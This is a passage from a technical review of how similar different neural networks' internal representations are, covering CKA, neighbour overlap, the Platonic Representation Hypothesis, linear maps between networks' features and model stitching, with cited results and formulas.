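| Strong ($c = 2$) | 0.24 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The scores differ because they are sensitive to different changes in the activations. Rotating a network's activations, shifting them all by the same amount or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but stretching them in a single direction does. Neighbour overlap is also unaffected by rotation and overall scale, and by any change to the distances that leaves each image's list of neighbours intact. Stretching the source activations in a single direction doesn't change a linear map's score, because the map can undo the stretch.

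Kornblith and colleagues saw this freedom as a weakness in a similarity score. They proved that a score unaffected by every reversible linear change can't distinguish between layers with at least as many independent units as there are images. They also tested scores on ten networks with the same ten-layer design, trained from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A score should rate each layer of one network as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA did so 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. So if a linear tail on A reproduces B's layer $j$, that doesn't establish that A was cut at the corresponding depth.

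Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which approximates the case of two networks trained on different images. Only the early layers were similar. Among networks trained on the same images, wider layers were more alike, and early layers needed less width than late ones to reach a high similarity score.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

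*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same events.

Part of their evidence comes from 78 vision networks with varied architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the networks by how many tasks from a standard set each did well, and measured neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. Networks in the more capable groups were more alike. This is encouraging for emulation, but the networks differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause.

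The rest of the evidence compares vision networks, given 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, given the captions. The score counts shared neighbours as before, with $k = 10$. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns by telling things that occur together from things that don't. Under their assumptions, the dot product of its activations for two observations becomes

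$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The fraction measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. It depends on the world, not the network, so any two networks that learned it perfectly would have the same table of dot products apart from the constant $c$. After centring, one network's activations would be a rotation of the other's. The argument strictly holds only if every observation keeps all the information about the event that produced it, which photographs and captions don't.

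Huh and colleagues offered three possible causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks. Second, larger networks can come closer to the best representation. Third, deep networks tend toward simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen with size. Only the third is clearly an inductive bias in the sense used here. Shared tasks and data could produce much of the same likeness.

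### How width, depth and sample size raise a score

Two unrelated sets of activations can reach a CKA of 0.5, so that score alone doesn't show that two networks are alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that chance similarity grows with the number of units relative to the number of images. With many units and few images, some units in one network will line up with some in the other by chance, and CKA adds up all these chance matches.

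For two tables of independent random numbers, each with $d$ units and $n$ images, the formula for CKA gives approximately

$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 1,024 images, that is 0.43 for layers of 768 units and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. The units of a real network are correlated, which lowers the figure, but it still rises with width when the number of images is fixed. Chance inflates neighbour overlap much less. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 images, however wide the networks are.

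Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, which also raises scores for deeper networks. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 32-layer networks give 1,024, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues proved that the expected maximum score for unrelated networks exceeds the average by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

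They corrected for both effects by calibration. One shuffles the images in one network's table, so that its activations for a dog might sit opposite the other network's activations for a bridge, and calculates the score again. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the score gets when there is no real correspondence. Let $\tau$ be the value that only 5% of such scores exceed. The calibrated score is

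$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

for a measure whose highest value is 1. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is the best over many pairs of layers, each repetition must use the same shuffle for every layer and again take the best.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances themselves, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

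*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation of this pattern. In its model, each object has a small set of attributes, such as "furry" or "outdoors", and a network represents the object as the sum of one direction for each attribute, plus some noise. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, two objects are close in every network whenever they share enough attributes. The distances still vary between networks because each one gives the attributes different strengths.

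Bangachev and colleagues also disputed that chance fully explains why wider networks look more alike. A wider layer has room for more nearly perpendicular directions, so attributes interfere less with each other. They warned that reasoning from tables of random numbers may not apply to activations with so much structure. But the calibration doesn't depend on that reasoning, because shuffling leaves each network's activations intact and breaks only the pairing of images. A real benefit of width should therefore remain after calibration, but little of the trend in CKA remained in the vision and language pairs.

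### Coarse and fine agreement

How much two networks agree on an image's nearest neighbours depends on how many candidates there are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as queries but enlarged the collection from which neighbours are drawn. For the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only one other vehicle to match, so that vehicle is the nearest match in both networks. With millions of candidates, the vision network's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

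Some fall in overlap is expected, because the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to the query than the ten nearest among 1,024. But two networks of the same kind, such as DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions), still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language stayed steady as the collection grew.

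This explains most of the disagreement with Gröger and colleagues. Ten neighbours among 1,024 images is about 1% of the collection, so what Gröger and colleagues called local agreement is agreement on broad categories by Koepke and colleagues' standard. Calibration can't reveal this, because it corrects for chance and the agreement on categories isn't due to chance. The two studies' measurements are compatible, but the studies differ on how close two images must be to count as "local".

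For emulation between vision networks, the similarity of two vision networks matters more than that of a vision and a language model. Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of vision networks on ImageNet using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the distances between all pairs of images in each network and measures how similarly the two networks rank those distances. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 scored about 0.82. They are closely related, so two networks with less in common might well score lower. Pairs of a vision and a language model reached only 51% to 58% of the level for two vision networks.

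On CKA, the same mixed pairs reached 83% to 92% of the vision level. The two measures differ so much because CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which activations vary most. Three directions accounted for 80% of its weight. RSA between vision and language was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only those three directions and 0.55 when they restored the rest. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA and still differ on almost everything except the broadest distinctions.

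*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions the contrast between local and global, because CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two respects. CKA covers all the images and depends on numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap covers only close images and ignores how far apart they are. To separate the two differences, the researchers built a measure that covers all the images but ignores distances. For each network, it joins the images by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that the two networks' trees share.

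In calibrated comparisons of the same kind of vision and language pairs, larger models shared more links, just as they shared more neighbours. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. concluded that convergence extends to global structure when that structure is measured only by which images are linked.

The tree is largely local, though, because it always links each image to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. A close correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore partly a result of how the tree is constructed. The study also used 1,024 images, so the agreement it found may be as coarse as the agreement Koepke and colleagues criticised.

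Its results on distance are more informative. You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two networks disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_A - \log D_B \rvert}{t}\right)$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the scaled distances in the two networks, and a smaller $t$ is stricter. At $t = 0.1$, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39, and the calibrated score was 39% of its unweighted value for neighbours and 35% for tree links. At $t = 0.01$, it was about 6% for both. Stricter weights necessarily lower the scores, but they also flattened the rise with model size. So the disappearance of the trend when Gröger and colleagues moved from neighbour overlap to CKA probably has more to do with distances than with the change from local to global.

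### Agreement up to a rotation

The studies so far compare what networks compute for an image. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) instead compared how changes to a hidden layer affect the output. For every word a language model can produce, or every class a vision network can predict, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the hidden layer most increases the score of that word or class. They then tested whether these directions are arranged similarly in two networks.

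In the late layers of language models from different families, the arrangements of word directions had an average CKA of 0.78. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that removes the chance component, and shuffling the words reduced the score to 0.002, so width can't explain it. They also fitted a rotation that carried one model's directions onto another's for 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 other words. Pushing the second model along a rotated direction changed its scores for other words in much the same pattern as pushing it along its own direction for the word. The correlation was 0.72, which is 92% of the 0.78 achieved by the best unrestricted linear map, which can stretch and shrink as well as rotate.

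The agreement between language and vision was much weaker. Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs without any text. They fitted a rotation on the names of nearly 600 classes and tested it on 120 others. A language model's rotated direction raised the score of the right class in every pairing, but only 23% as much as the vision network's own direction did. About two-thirds of that rise also went to closely related classes. The best linear map reached 27%, so a rotation captured most of the modest part that any linear map could carry across.

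DINOv2, which learns from images without labels and has no built-in output that names things, was an exception. Its activations agreed with those of language models, but its output directions, calculated with a small classifier added on top, agreed less well than those of a network with randomised layers. Two networks can therefore arrange images alike while their later layers use the activations differently. This is a reason to run the functional test on an emulating tail, by feeding its output into the rest of B, as well as calculating R².

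Murphy and Brostow's high CKA of 0.78 is compatible with the calibrated results of Gröger and colleagues because the two measure different things. Murphy and Brostow's figure comes from pairs of language models and describes directions that affect the output, whereas Gröger and colleagues compared activations across vision and language.

### What likeness predicts for emulation

A CKA of 1 means that one layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other on the images tested, so a linear tail could emulate it perfectly on those images. At lower scores, it matters which directions of activation the layers share. Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights shared mainly the directions in which their activations vary most. The last hidden layer, with 64 units, had about ten such directions, matching the number of classes.

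Gradient descent learns along those high-variance directions first. A tail trained on such a pair should therefore reach a moderate R² within a few steps, then improve slowly as it fits features that vary less and that the networks may not share. The fast start could come entirely from both networks having learned the same ten classes. Shuffling B's activations within each class would test this.

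How alike two networks are before tuning doesn't determine whether one can emulate the other. In the example of the four animals, CKA was only 0.24 when A's colour unit was strong, but a linear map could still recover B perfectly from A by ignoring colour. When the colour unit was weak, CKA was 0.97, but B held no information about colour, so no tail attached to B could have supplied it. CKA and neighbour overlap also give the same score whichever network is the source, while emulation can work well in one direction and badly in the other.

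The CIFAR results suggest that if A and B are trained on different images, their early layers will resemble each other more than their late layers do. But the tail takes its input from a late point in A, and comparing early layers can't show whether their information is still present at that point.

A high similarity score also doesn't show why two networks are alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score may not reflect anything the networks learned.

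## Predicting one network's features from another's with a single linear layer

The smallest possible tail is a single linear layer on top of A's last features, the activations just before its classifier. This layer can only compute weighted sums of those features, so it can reproduce B's features only to the extent that they can be approximated this way.

### Fitting and scoring the map

Let $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ be the two networks' features for an image $x$. The usual method is ridge regression, which chooses the matrix $M$ that minimises

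$$\sum_i \lVert M f_A(x_i) - f_B(x_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_F^2$$

The sum is the squared error on the training images. The extra term penalises large weights, which keeps the map from exploiting chance correlations when there are few images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the tables of features with one row per image, the best matrix has an exact formula:

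$$M = F_B^\top F_A \, (F_A^\top F_A + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Nobody has to train such a tail step by step. For a linear map, then, "quickly" is best taken to mean "from few images".

Researchers score the map by R² or by the functional test. For the functional test here, they pass the mapped features to B's classifier, a matrix $C_B$ that turns features into class scores, and count how often $C_B M f_A(x)$ gives the right class. They compare this accuracy with different baselines. Suppose A alone reaches 80%, B alone reaches 75%, and B's classifier reaches 76% on A's mapped features. The mapped features then reach 95% of A's accuracy and 101% of B's.

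### Ten networks trained on the same photographs

McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, fitted linear maps between ten convolutional networks of very different designs. All ten were trained on ImageNet, and they had between 1,024 and 4,320 features and accuracies from 71.1% to 82.9%. The researchers fitted a map for every ordered pair of networks on the 1.3 million training images, without using the labels or classifiers, and tested each map on 50,000 other images.

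The median change was a loss of 1.9% of A's own accuracy, and the worst was a loss of 11.6%. The control was a copy of PNASNet-Large with untrained weights. Its features never gave more than about 5% accuracy in any trained network's classifier. This is far below what any trained network reached, but about 50 times the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes, so even an untrained network's features contain some useful information.

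| Source A | Target B | A's own accuracy | B's own accuracy | B's classifier on A's mapped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | ResNet-v2-152 | 82.9% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | PNASNet-Large | 78.7% | 82.9% | 75.5% |
| Inception-v1 | Inception-v2 | 71.1% | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| PNASNet-Large, untrained | PNASNet-Large | 0.07% | 82.9% | 5.5% |
| PNASNet-Large | PNASNet-Large, untrained | 82.9% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

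The top row shows a problem with using accuracy to measure emulation. If the map had reproduced ResNet-v2-152's features exactly, the classifier would have given the same answers as that network and scored 78.7%. It scored 82.5%, so the mapped features must differ from the real ones in a way that improves accuracy. McNeely-White and colleagues suggest that some of PNASNet's extra information passes through the map.

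### How a map can score well without matching any features

McNeely-White and colleagues also proved that a map can keep all of A's accuracy without resembling B's features at all. Write the networks' class scores as $C_A f_A(x)$ and $C_B f_B(x)$. Suppose that B has at least as many features as there are classes, and that the rows of $C_B$ are linearly independent, as they were in all the networks in the study. Then $C_B$ has a right inverse $C_B^{+}$, meaning that $C_B C_B^{+}$ is the identity matrix. Now build the map from the two classifiers alone:

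$$M^{*} = C_B^{+} C_A$$

B's classifier, applied to the mapped features, gives

$$C_B M^{*} f_A(x) = C_B C_B^{+} C_A f_A(x) = C_A f_A(x)$$

These are A's own class scores, for every possible image. B's features appear nowhere in the derivation.

Suppose, for example, that the only classes are dog and cat. A has two features, its scores for dog and cat. B has three, and its classifier uses the first as the dog score and the second as the cat score, and ignores the third. $M^{*}$ then copies A's two features into B's first two places and puts a zero in the third. If A's features for an image are (3, 1), the mapped features are (3, 1, 0), and B's classifier predicts "dog", as A would. B's real features for that image might be (2, 5, 40), in which case B itself would predict "cat". The map would keep A's accuracy even if B's real features were random numbers for every image.

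McNeely-White and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their maps to B's features without using either classifier. The last row of the table supports their approach. By the construction above, some map would make the untrained network's classifier 82.9% accurate on PNASNet's features, but ridge regression didn't find it, and accuracy stayed at 0.07%. This row doesn't show how well the map reproduced the untrained features, because the untrained classifier is no better than chance even on its own network's features.

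Even when the map is fitted properly, accuracy measures only part of how well it reproduces B's layer. A classifier that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores leaves at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any score. A map could get all of these directions wrong without losing accuracy, so high accuracy counts as emulation only if R² is also high.

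### Networks trained on different images

All ten ImageNet networks had learned the same labels from the same photographs. McNeely-White and colleagues came closer to testing different training images with four face-recognition networks, some of which had trained on different sets of people. One training set had about 494,000 pictures of 10,575 people, another had 3.3 million of 9,131 people, and a third, which two of the networks shared, had 10 million of 100,000 people. Each network turns a face into a vector of 512 numbers, and two pictures count as the same person if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Each network's classifier is discarded after training, so nobody can build a map from its weights.

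The researchers fitted each map on only 2,700 pairs of different photographs of the same person. The map had to turn A's features for one photograph into B's features for the other. The researchers then compared A's mapped features for one new picture with B's features for another to judge whether both showed the same person. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0% from A's own level of about 99%, and by at most 0.65% when the two networks had the same architecture but different training sets. Without a map, accuracy was close to chance.

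This is good evidence that networks can learn linearly related features from different people's faces. But the map was fitted only to what two photographs of one person have in common, so the result doesn't show whether it could reproduce B's response to a particular pose or lighting. All four networks had also learned the same task, telling people apart.

In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) mapped features from networks trained only on ImageNet to those of CLIP, which had learned a different task from a much larger collection of captioned pictures. CLIP can classify a picture without a trained classifier because it turns text into vectors of the same kind as its image features. Given phrases such as "a photo of a dog", it picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. If a linear map carries another network's features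 into this space, the same phrases should let that network classify pictures too.

Linear maps from ImageNet networks to CLIP kept a high share of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet classes. Many pairs of networks in the study had an R² above 0.6, with higher values when the two networks shared an architecture or a training method. Some of the accuracy on ImageNet classes could come from what the source networks had already learned about those classes. It is more convincing that vision transformers trained without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most of the networks also named colours better than CLIP itself, but most read digits only slightly better than chance. Networks trained on ImageNet may hold little information about digits, or the ImageNet photographs used to fit the maps may have included too few of them.

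Moayeri and colleagues report in their appendix that six passes through the photographs were enough to fit their maps by gradient descent, provided they first rescaled every network's features to the same variance. They also varied the number of images used to fit a map to a ResNet trained without labels. A random fifth of ImageNet's training images, about 256,000, was roughly enough to reach the target's own accuracy. Using only the images from about a third of the classes was also roughly enough. This makes it unlikely that the map only learned average features for each class, since averages for a third of the classes would be of little use for the rest. However, ImageNet has many closely related classes, so those averages could still help with some of the others.

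The same appendix describes some maps to CLIP that were trained on labels, to get the right class instead of the right features. These did about 5% better than maps fitted to features on tasks related to ImageNet, and about 11% worse on unrelated tasks. A map trained to get the right class can discard any information it doesn't use for that, so it is a poorer test of emulation.

### How the number of features limits a linear map

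Maps from CLIP to the other networks worked less well. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP's relatively small number of features. A linear map can't add dimensions, so if A has 512 features and B has 2,048, the map's outputs all lie in a 512-dimensional subspace of B's space.

How much this costs depends on how B's variation is spread. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of B's features along their principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, in order. However similar the two networks are, a map from $d_A$ features can't do better than

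$$R^2 \le \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{d_A}}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{d_B}}$$

If A has two features and B has four with equal variances, the best possible R² for predicting B's features from A's is 0.5. If B's variances are 8, 4, 2 and 2, the best possible R² is 0.75. If the last two variances are almost zero, having only two features in A barely lowers the best possible R².

Trained networks are closer to the last case. Moayeri and colleagues note that features tend to have a low effective dimension, because many are nearly combinations of others. A shortage of dimensions may therefore lower R² only a little but lower accuracy more, if B's classifier relies on features that vary little. CLIP, which learned from captions, may also never have learned some of the distinctions that ImageNet's labels require. Reducing both networks' features to the same number of dimensions before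 fitting would help separate these explanations.

The researchers did something similar for a different purpose, keeping only the 40 principal directions with the most variance in each network and refitting the maps. Among the CLIP networks, and among ResNets trained either with or without labels, each direction in one network mostly predicted the direction of the same rank by variance in the other, though the match weakened at lower ranks. Vision transformers trained with labels did not show this pattern. The pattern resembles the finding by Kornblith and colleagues that two small networks shared mainly the directions in which they varied most.

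A source network with many features has an advantage, because the linear map has more features to combine. In McNeely-White and colleagues' experiment, the two widest networks, with more than 4,000 features each, never lost more than 2.2% of their accuracy. But width alone doesn't explain which networks make good sources, because these two were also the most accurate, and Inception-ResNet-v2, with only 1,536 features, never lost more than 1.9%.

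### What people use the maps for

Researchers now use linear maps to CLIP to describe other networks in words. Moayeri and colleagues applied them to the class directions in the final layers of three ImageNet classifiers and had a language model turn each result into a one-word caption. Human judges found the caption relevant to the class in 92% to 95% of cases.

In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use the same kind of map, fitted on 20% of ImageNet, but criticise the way Moayeri and colleagues applied it. For a picture that a classifier labels "cat", the original method might return "cushions", because cushions fill much of the picture. A linear map can read the cushions from the classifier's features, even though they have little to do with the label. Yamauchi and colleagues instead find the units that contributed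 most to the decision, generate an image that strongly activates them and map that image's features to CLIP. For the cat, this gives "whisker spots".

Maps between face networks can also threaten privacy. McNeely-White and colleagues report that they used their technique to identify an anonymous person in one database by matching them to a named picture in another.

### When a linear map must exist

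Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under certain conditions two networks' last features must be linear transformations of each other. The theorem covers networks that calculate the probability of class $y$ for image $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(g(y)^\top f(x)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(g(y')^\top f(x)\big)}$$

where $g(y)$ is the classifier's row of weights for that class. Most image classifiers have this form. Suppose that a second network, with features $f'$ and class weights $g'$, assigns exactly the same probabilities to every image. Then the ratio of the probabilities of any two classes, $y_1$ and $y_2$, is the same in both networks. The sums cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

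$$\big(g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(y_1) - g'(y_2)\big)^\top f'(x)$$

Each pair of classes provides one such equation. If both networks have $m$ features, take $m$ pairs of classes and put the differences in class weights side by side as the columns of two square matrices, $L$ and $L'$. All the equations together read $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then

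$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top f'(x)$$

So a single matrix turns one network's features into the other's, however different their architectures.

The theorem requires A and B to give identical probabilities, so it doesn't apply if they learned different classes, because their probabilities aren't comparable. It covers only the last features, not earlier layers. The matrices must also be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, and this takes at least $m + 1$ classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the theorem allows at most 999 features. All ten of McNeely-White and colleagues' networks have at least 1,024, so it doesn't cover them, although their paper cites it as a theoretical basis for the results. The construction from classifier weights needs at least 1,000 features. With that many in an ImageNet network, a map can keep A's full accuracy without matching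 B's features. With 999 or fewer, identical probabilities force the features to match if the diversity condition holds.

Roeder and colleagues ran experiments that agree with the theory even where its conditions hold only approximately. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 to recognise which bottom half of a picture belonged with a given top half. The two networks' features became closer to linearly related with longer training, more data and wider layers. Across four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last hidden layers were much more closely linearly related than three earlier layers. This suggests that a single matrix may not emulate a layer deep inside B well.

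Separately trained networks never assign identical probabilities, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical probabilities don't guarantee linearly related features. For example, two networks could each have two features and give each class its own direction around a circle, but put the classes in different orders. If both networks are very confident, each gives nearly all the probability to the right class, so the order barely affects the probabilities. No linear map can undo the reordering, however. As the networks in the paper's numerical example became more confident, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The features' mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0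 for none, stayed at about 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a ResNet with two features on CIFAR-10 more than once. In one run the trucks ended up between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks did equally well on test images, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Both networks had the same architecture, dataset and task, so a poor linear fit doesn't prove that two networks have different inductive biases. Two features is an extreme case, though, and in the paper's experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar features.

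A later paper gives a more useful guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the class scores before they become probabilities, and prove that close scores do imply nearly linearly related features, again for networks with the same classes and the same number of features. They also prove a bound based on the KL divergence, but it is too loose to be useful. If no class ever receives a probability below $\tau$, the squared distance between the scores is at most

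$$\frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau} \times \text{KL divergence}$$

With 1,000 classes, $\tau$ can't exceed 0.001, so the multiplier is at least 190,000. The bound is therefore uninformative about two networks' features unless the networks agree almost perfectly.

### Why good prediction is weak evidence of a shared mechanism

A linear map compares the results of two computations, which can match even when the computations differ. One program might find an image's average brightness by adding up its rows, and another by adding up its columns. Each program's output would predict the other's with an R² of 1.

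How far a good score should raise one's confidence that two networks share a mechanism depends on how often networks that don't share it score as well. By Bayes' rule, the odds change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{good score} \mid \text{shared mechanism})}{P(\text{good score} \mid \text{different mechanisms})}$$

If 95% of pairs with a shared mechanism reach a given score and 85% of other pairs do too, reaching that score raises the odds of a shared mechanism by a factor of only 1.12. McNeely-White and colleagues' results suggest that this factor is close to 1 when the score is accuracy, since nearly all the networks they tested could replace one another despite very different designs.

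Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well a linear map from each one predicts recordings from an animal's brain, and sometimes conclude that the brain works like the network that predicts best. Han and colleagues tested this inference in the experiment described earlier by replacing the brain with artificial networks of known architecture. For several layers, the network that predicted best had a different architecture from the one it was predicting.

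They then asked an easier question: whether the scores could at least be used to distinguish a convolutional target from a transformer. They used 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as sources, leaving out the target's exact architecture. The scores of the two groups overlapped for almost every layer. With linear regression, the groups' average scores did not differ significantly for 10 layers: three in the convolutional network VGG13, six in ResNet34 and one in a large vision transformer. CKA, the similarity score that needs no fitted map, had always identified the right architecture when it was among the candidates, but here it failed to separate the groups for 15 layers. Convolution and attention are about as different as inductive biases in vision networks get. If a linear map often can't distinguish them, a good fit alone can't show that A and B share either bias.

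Identification of the true architecture did improve in deeper layers, and Han and colleagues describe linear regression as reasonably good at it under ideal conditions, with no noise and the true architecture among the candidates.

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted a linear layer to each of 20 vision networks so that its features predicted these choices. They then used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices, with enough noise to make them as variable as people's, and fitted new linear layers for all 20 networks to those choices. The network that generated the choices should have predicted them best, but even with millions of choices it did so less than 80% of the time (chance was 5%). The errors were systematic, as some networks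 tended to predict best even when another network had generated the choices. They traced the errors mainly to the fitted layer changing how each network arranged the pictures, and to the effective number of dimensions after fitting.

Part of the problem seems to be that a linear map is so flexible. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) compared how well different similarity scores separate families of vision networks, using d′, which is higher when networks score as more similar within families than between them. Matching individual units gave a d′ of 3.59, allowing any rotation gave 3.03, and allowing any linear map gave 2.02. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports the same order and suggests this may be because the information a linear map can extract is more consistent across families than the way each family arranges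 it. If so, a linear tail succeeds by removing many of the differences between architectures.

In an extreme case that Han and colleagues noticed, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. The recordings and the artificial network aren't perfectly comparable targets, but a score that comes out about the same for a monkey's brain and a second AlexNet is a poor guide to mechanism.

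## Joining half of one network to half of another

In stitching, researchers connect the early half of network A to the late half of network B through a small trained layer. They judge success mainly by whether the joined network still gives the right answers.

### How stitching works

An experimenter cuts A after layer $k$ and B after layer $j$, freezes every weight in both networks and puts a connecting layer $T$ between them. For an image $x$, the joined network computes

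$$B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le k}(x))\big)$$

where $B_{>j}$ is the late half of B, called the receiver. In convolutional networks, $T$ is usually a 1-by-1 convolution. In transformers, it is a matrix that acts on each patch vector separately. The layer is weak on purpose. It can reorder, rescale and combine features, but any more complicated computation has to happen in the two frozen halves.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguished two ways of finding $T$. Direct matching is emulation with a one-layer tail: it fits $T$ to B's activations and ignores everything B does after layer $j$. Task-loss matching runs each image through the whole joined network and adjusts $T$ to improve the final answer:

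$$\min_T \sum_i \ell\big(B_{>j}(T(A_{\le k}(x_i))),\; y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $y_i$ is either the image's label or the answer that B itself gives for the image.

Task-loss matching isn't emulation, because its formula doesn't include $B_j$. The connecting layer may produce any activations that the receiver turns into the right answer. Most stitching studies have nevertheless used task-loss matching and judged the result by the joined network's accuracy. They usually report this as a percentage of B's own accuracy (relative accuracy) or as the rise in error, in percentage points (the stitching penalty).

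### Donors trained on other datasets

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and were the first to try it across datasets. Their receiver was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. After training on ImageNet, it misclassified 43% of test images. They replaced its first layers with those of each of three donor networks, which had a similar but not identical structure. One donor was trained on ImageNet, one on MIT Places (a collection of scene photographs) and one on a mixture of the two. They trained the connecting layer on ImageNet images and their labels.

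| Last layer taken from the donor | Error, ImageNet donor | Error, mixed donor | Error, Places donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi joined the halves without a trained connecting layer, the error was above 99%. With one, the first layer worked equally well whichever photographs the donor had trained on. By Conv5, even the ImageNet donor raised the error by 7 percentage points, because it was a separately trained network of slightly different design. The Places donor raised it by another 15. Those 15 points reflect its different training, but Places differs from ImageNet in both its photographs and its classes, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. With a donor trained on both collections, the error was almost as low as with the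 ImageNet donor.

With an error of 65%, the joined network still chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 35% of images. Places features at Conv5 therefore hold a good deal of information that an ImageNet classifier can use. Lenc and Vedaldi didn't test an untrained donor, which would have shown how much of this accuracy depended on training the donor.

Csiszárik and colleagues tried a bigger change of task. They stitched a network trained on ImageNet into one trained to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about each face in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. With task-loss matching, relative accuracy fell only from 99.77% at the earliest cut to 97.02% at the last. But for many of the questions, one answer is much more common than the other, and the researchers point out that always giving the more common answer would score 87.63%. The table below rescales their results to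 show how much of the receiver's advantage over this baseline the joined network kept.

| Cut | CelebA donor, direct matching | CelebA donor, task loss | ImageNet donor, direct matching | ImageNet donor, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (3a) | 96% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| Middle (4d) | 90% | 99% | 47% | 87% |
| Last (5b) | 99% | 101% | 64% | 76% |

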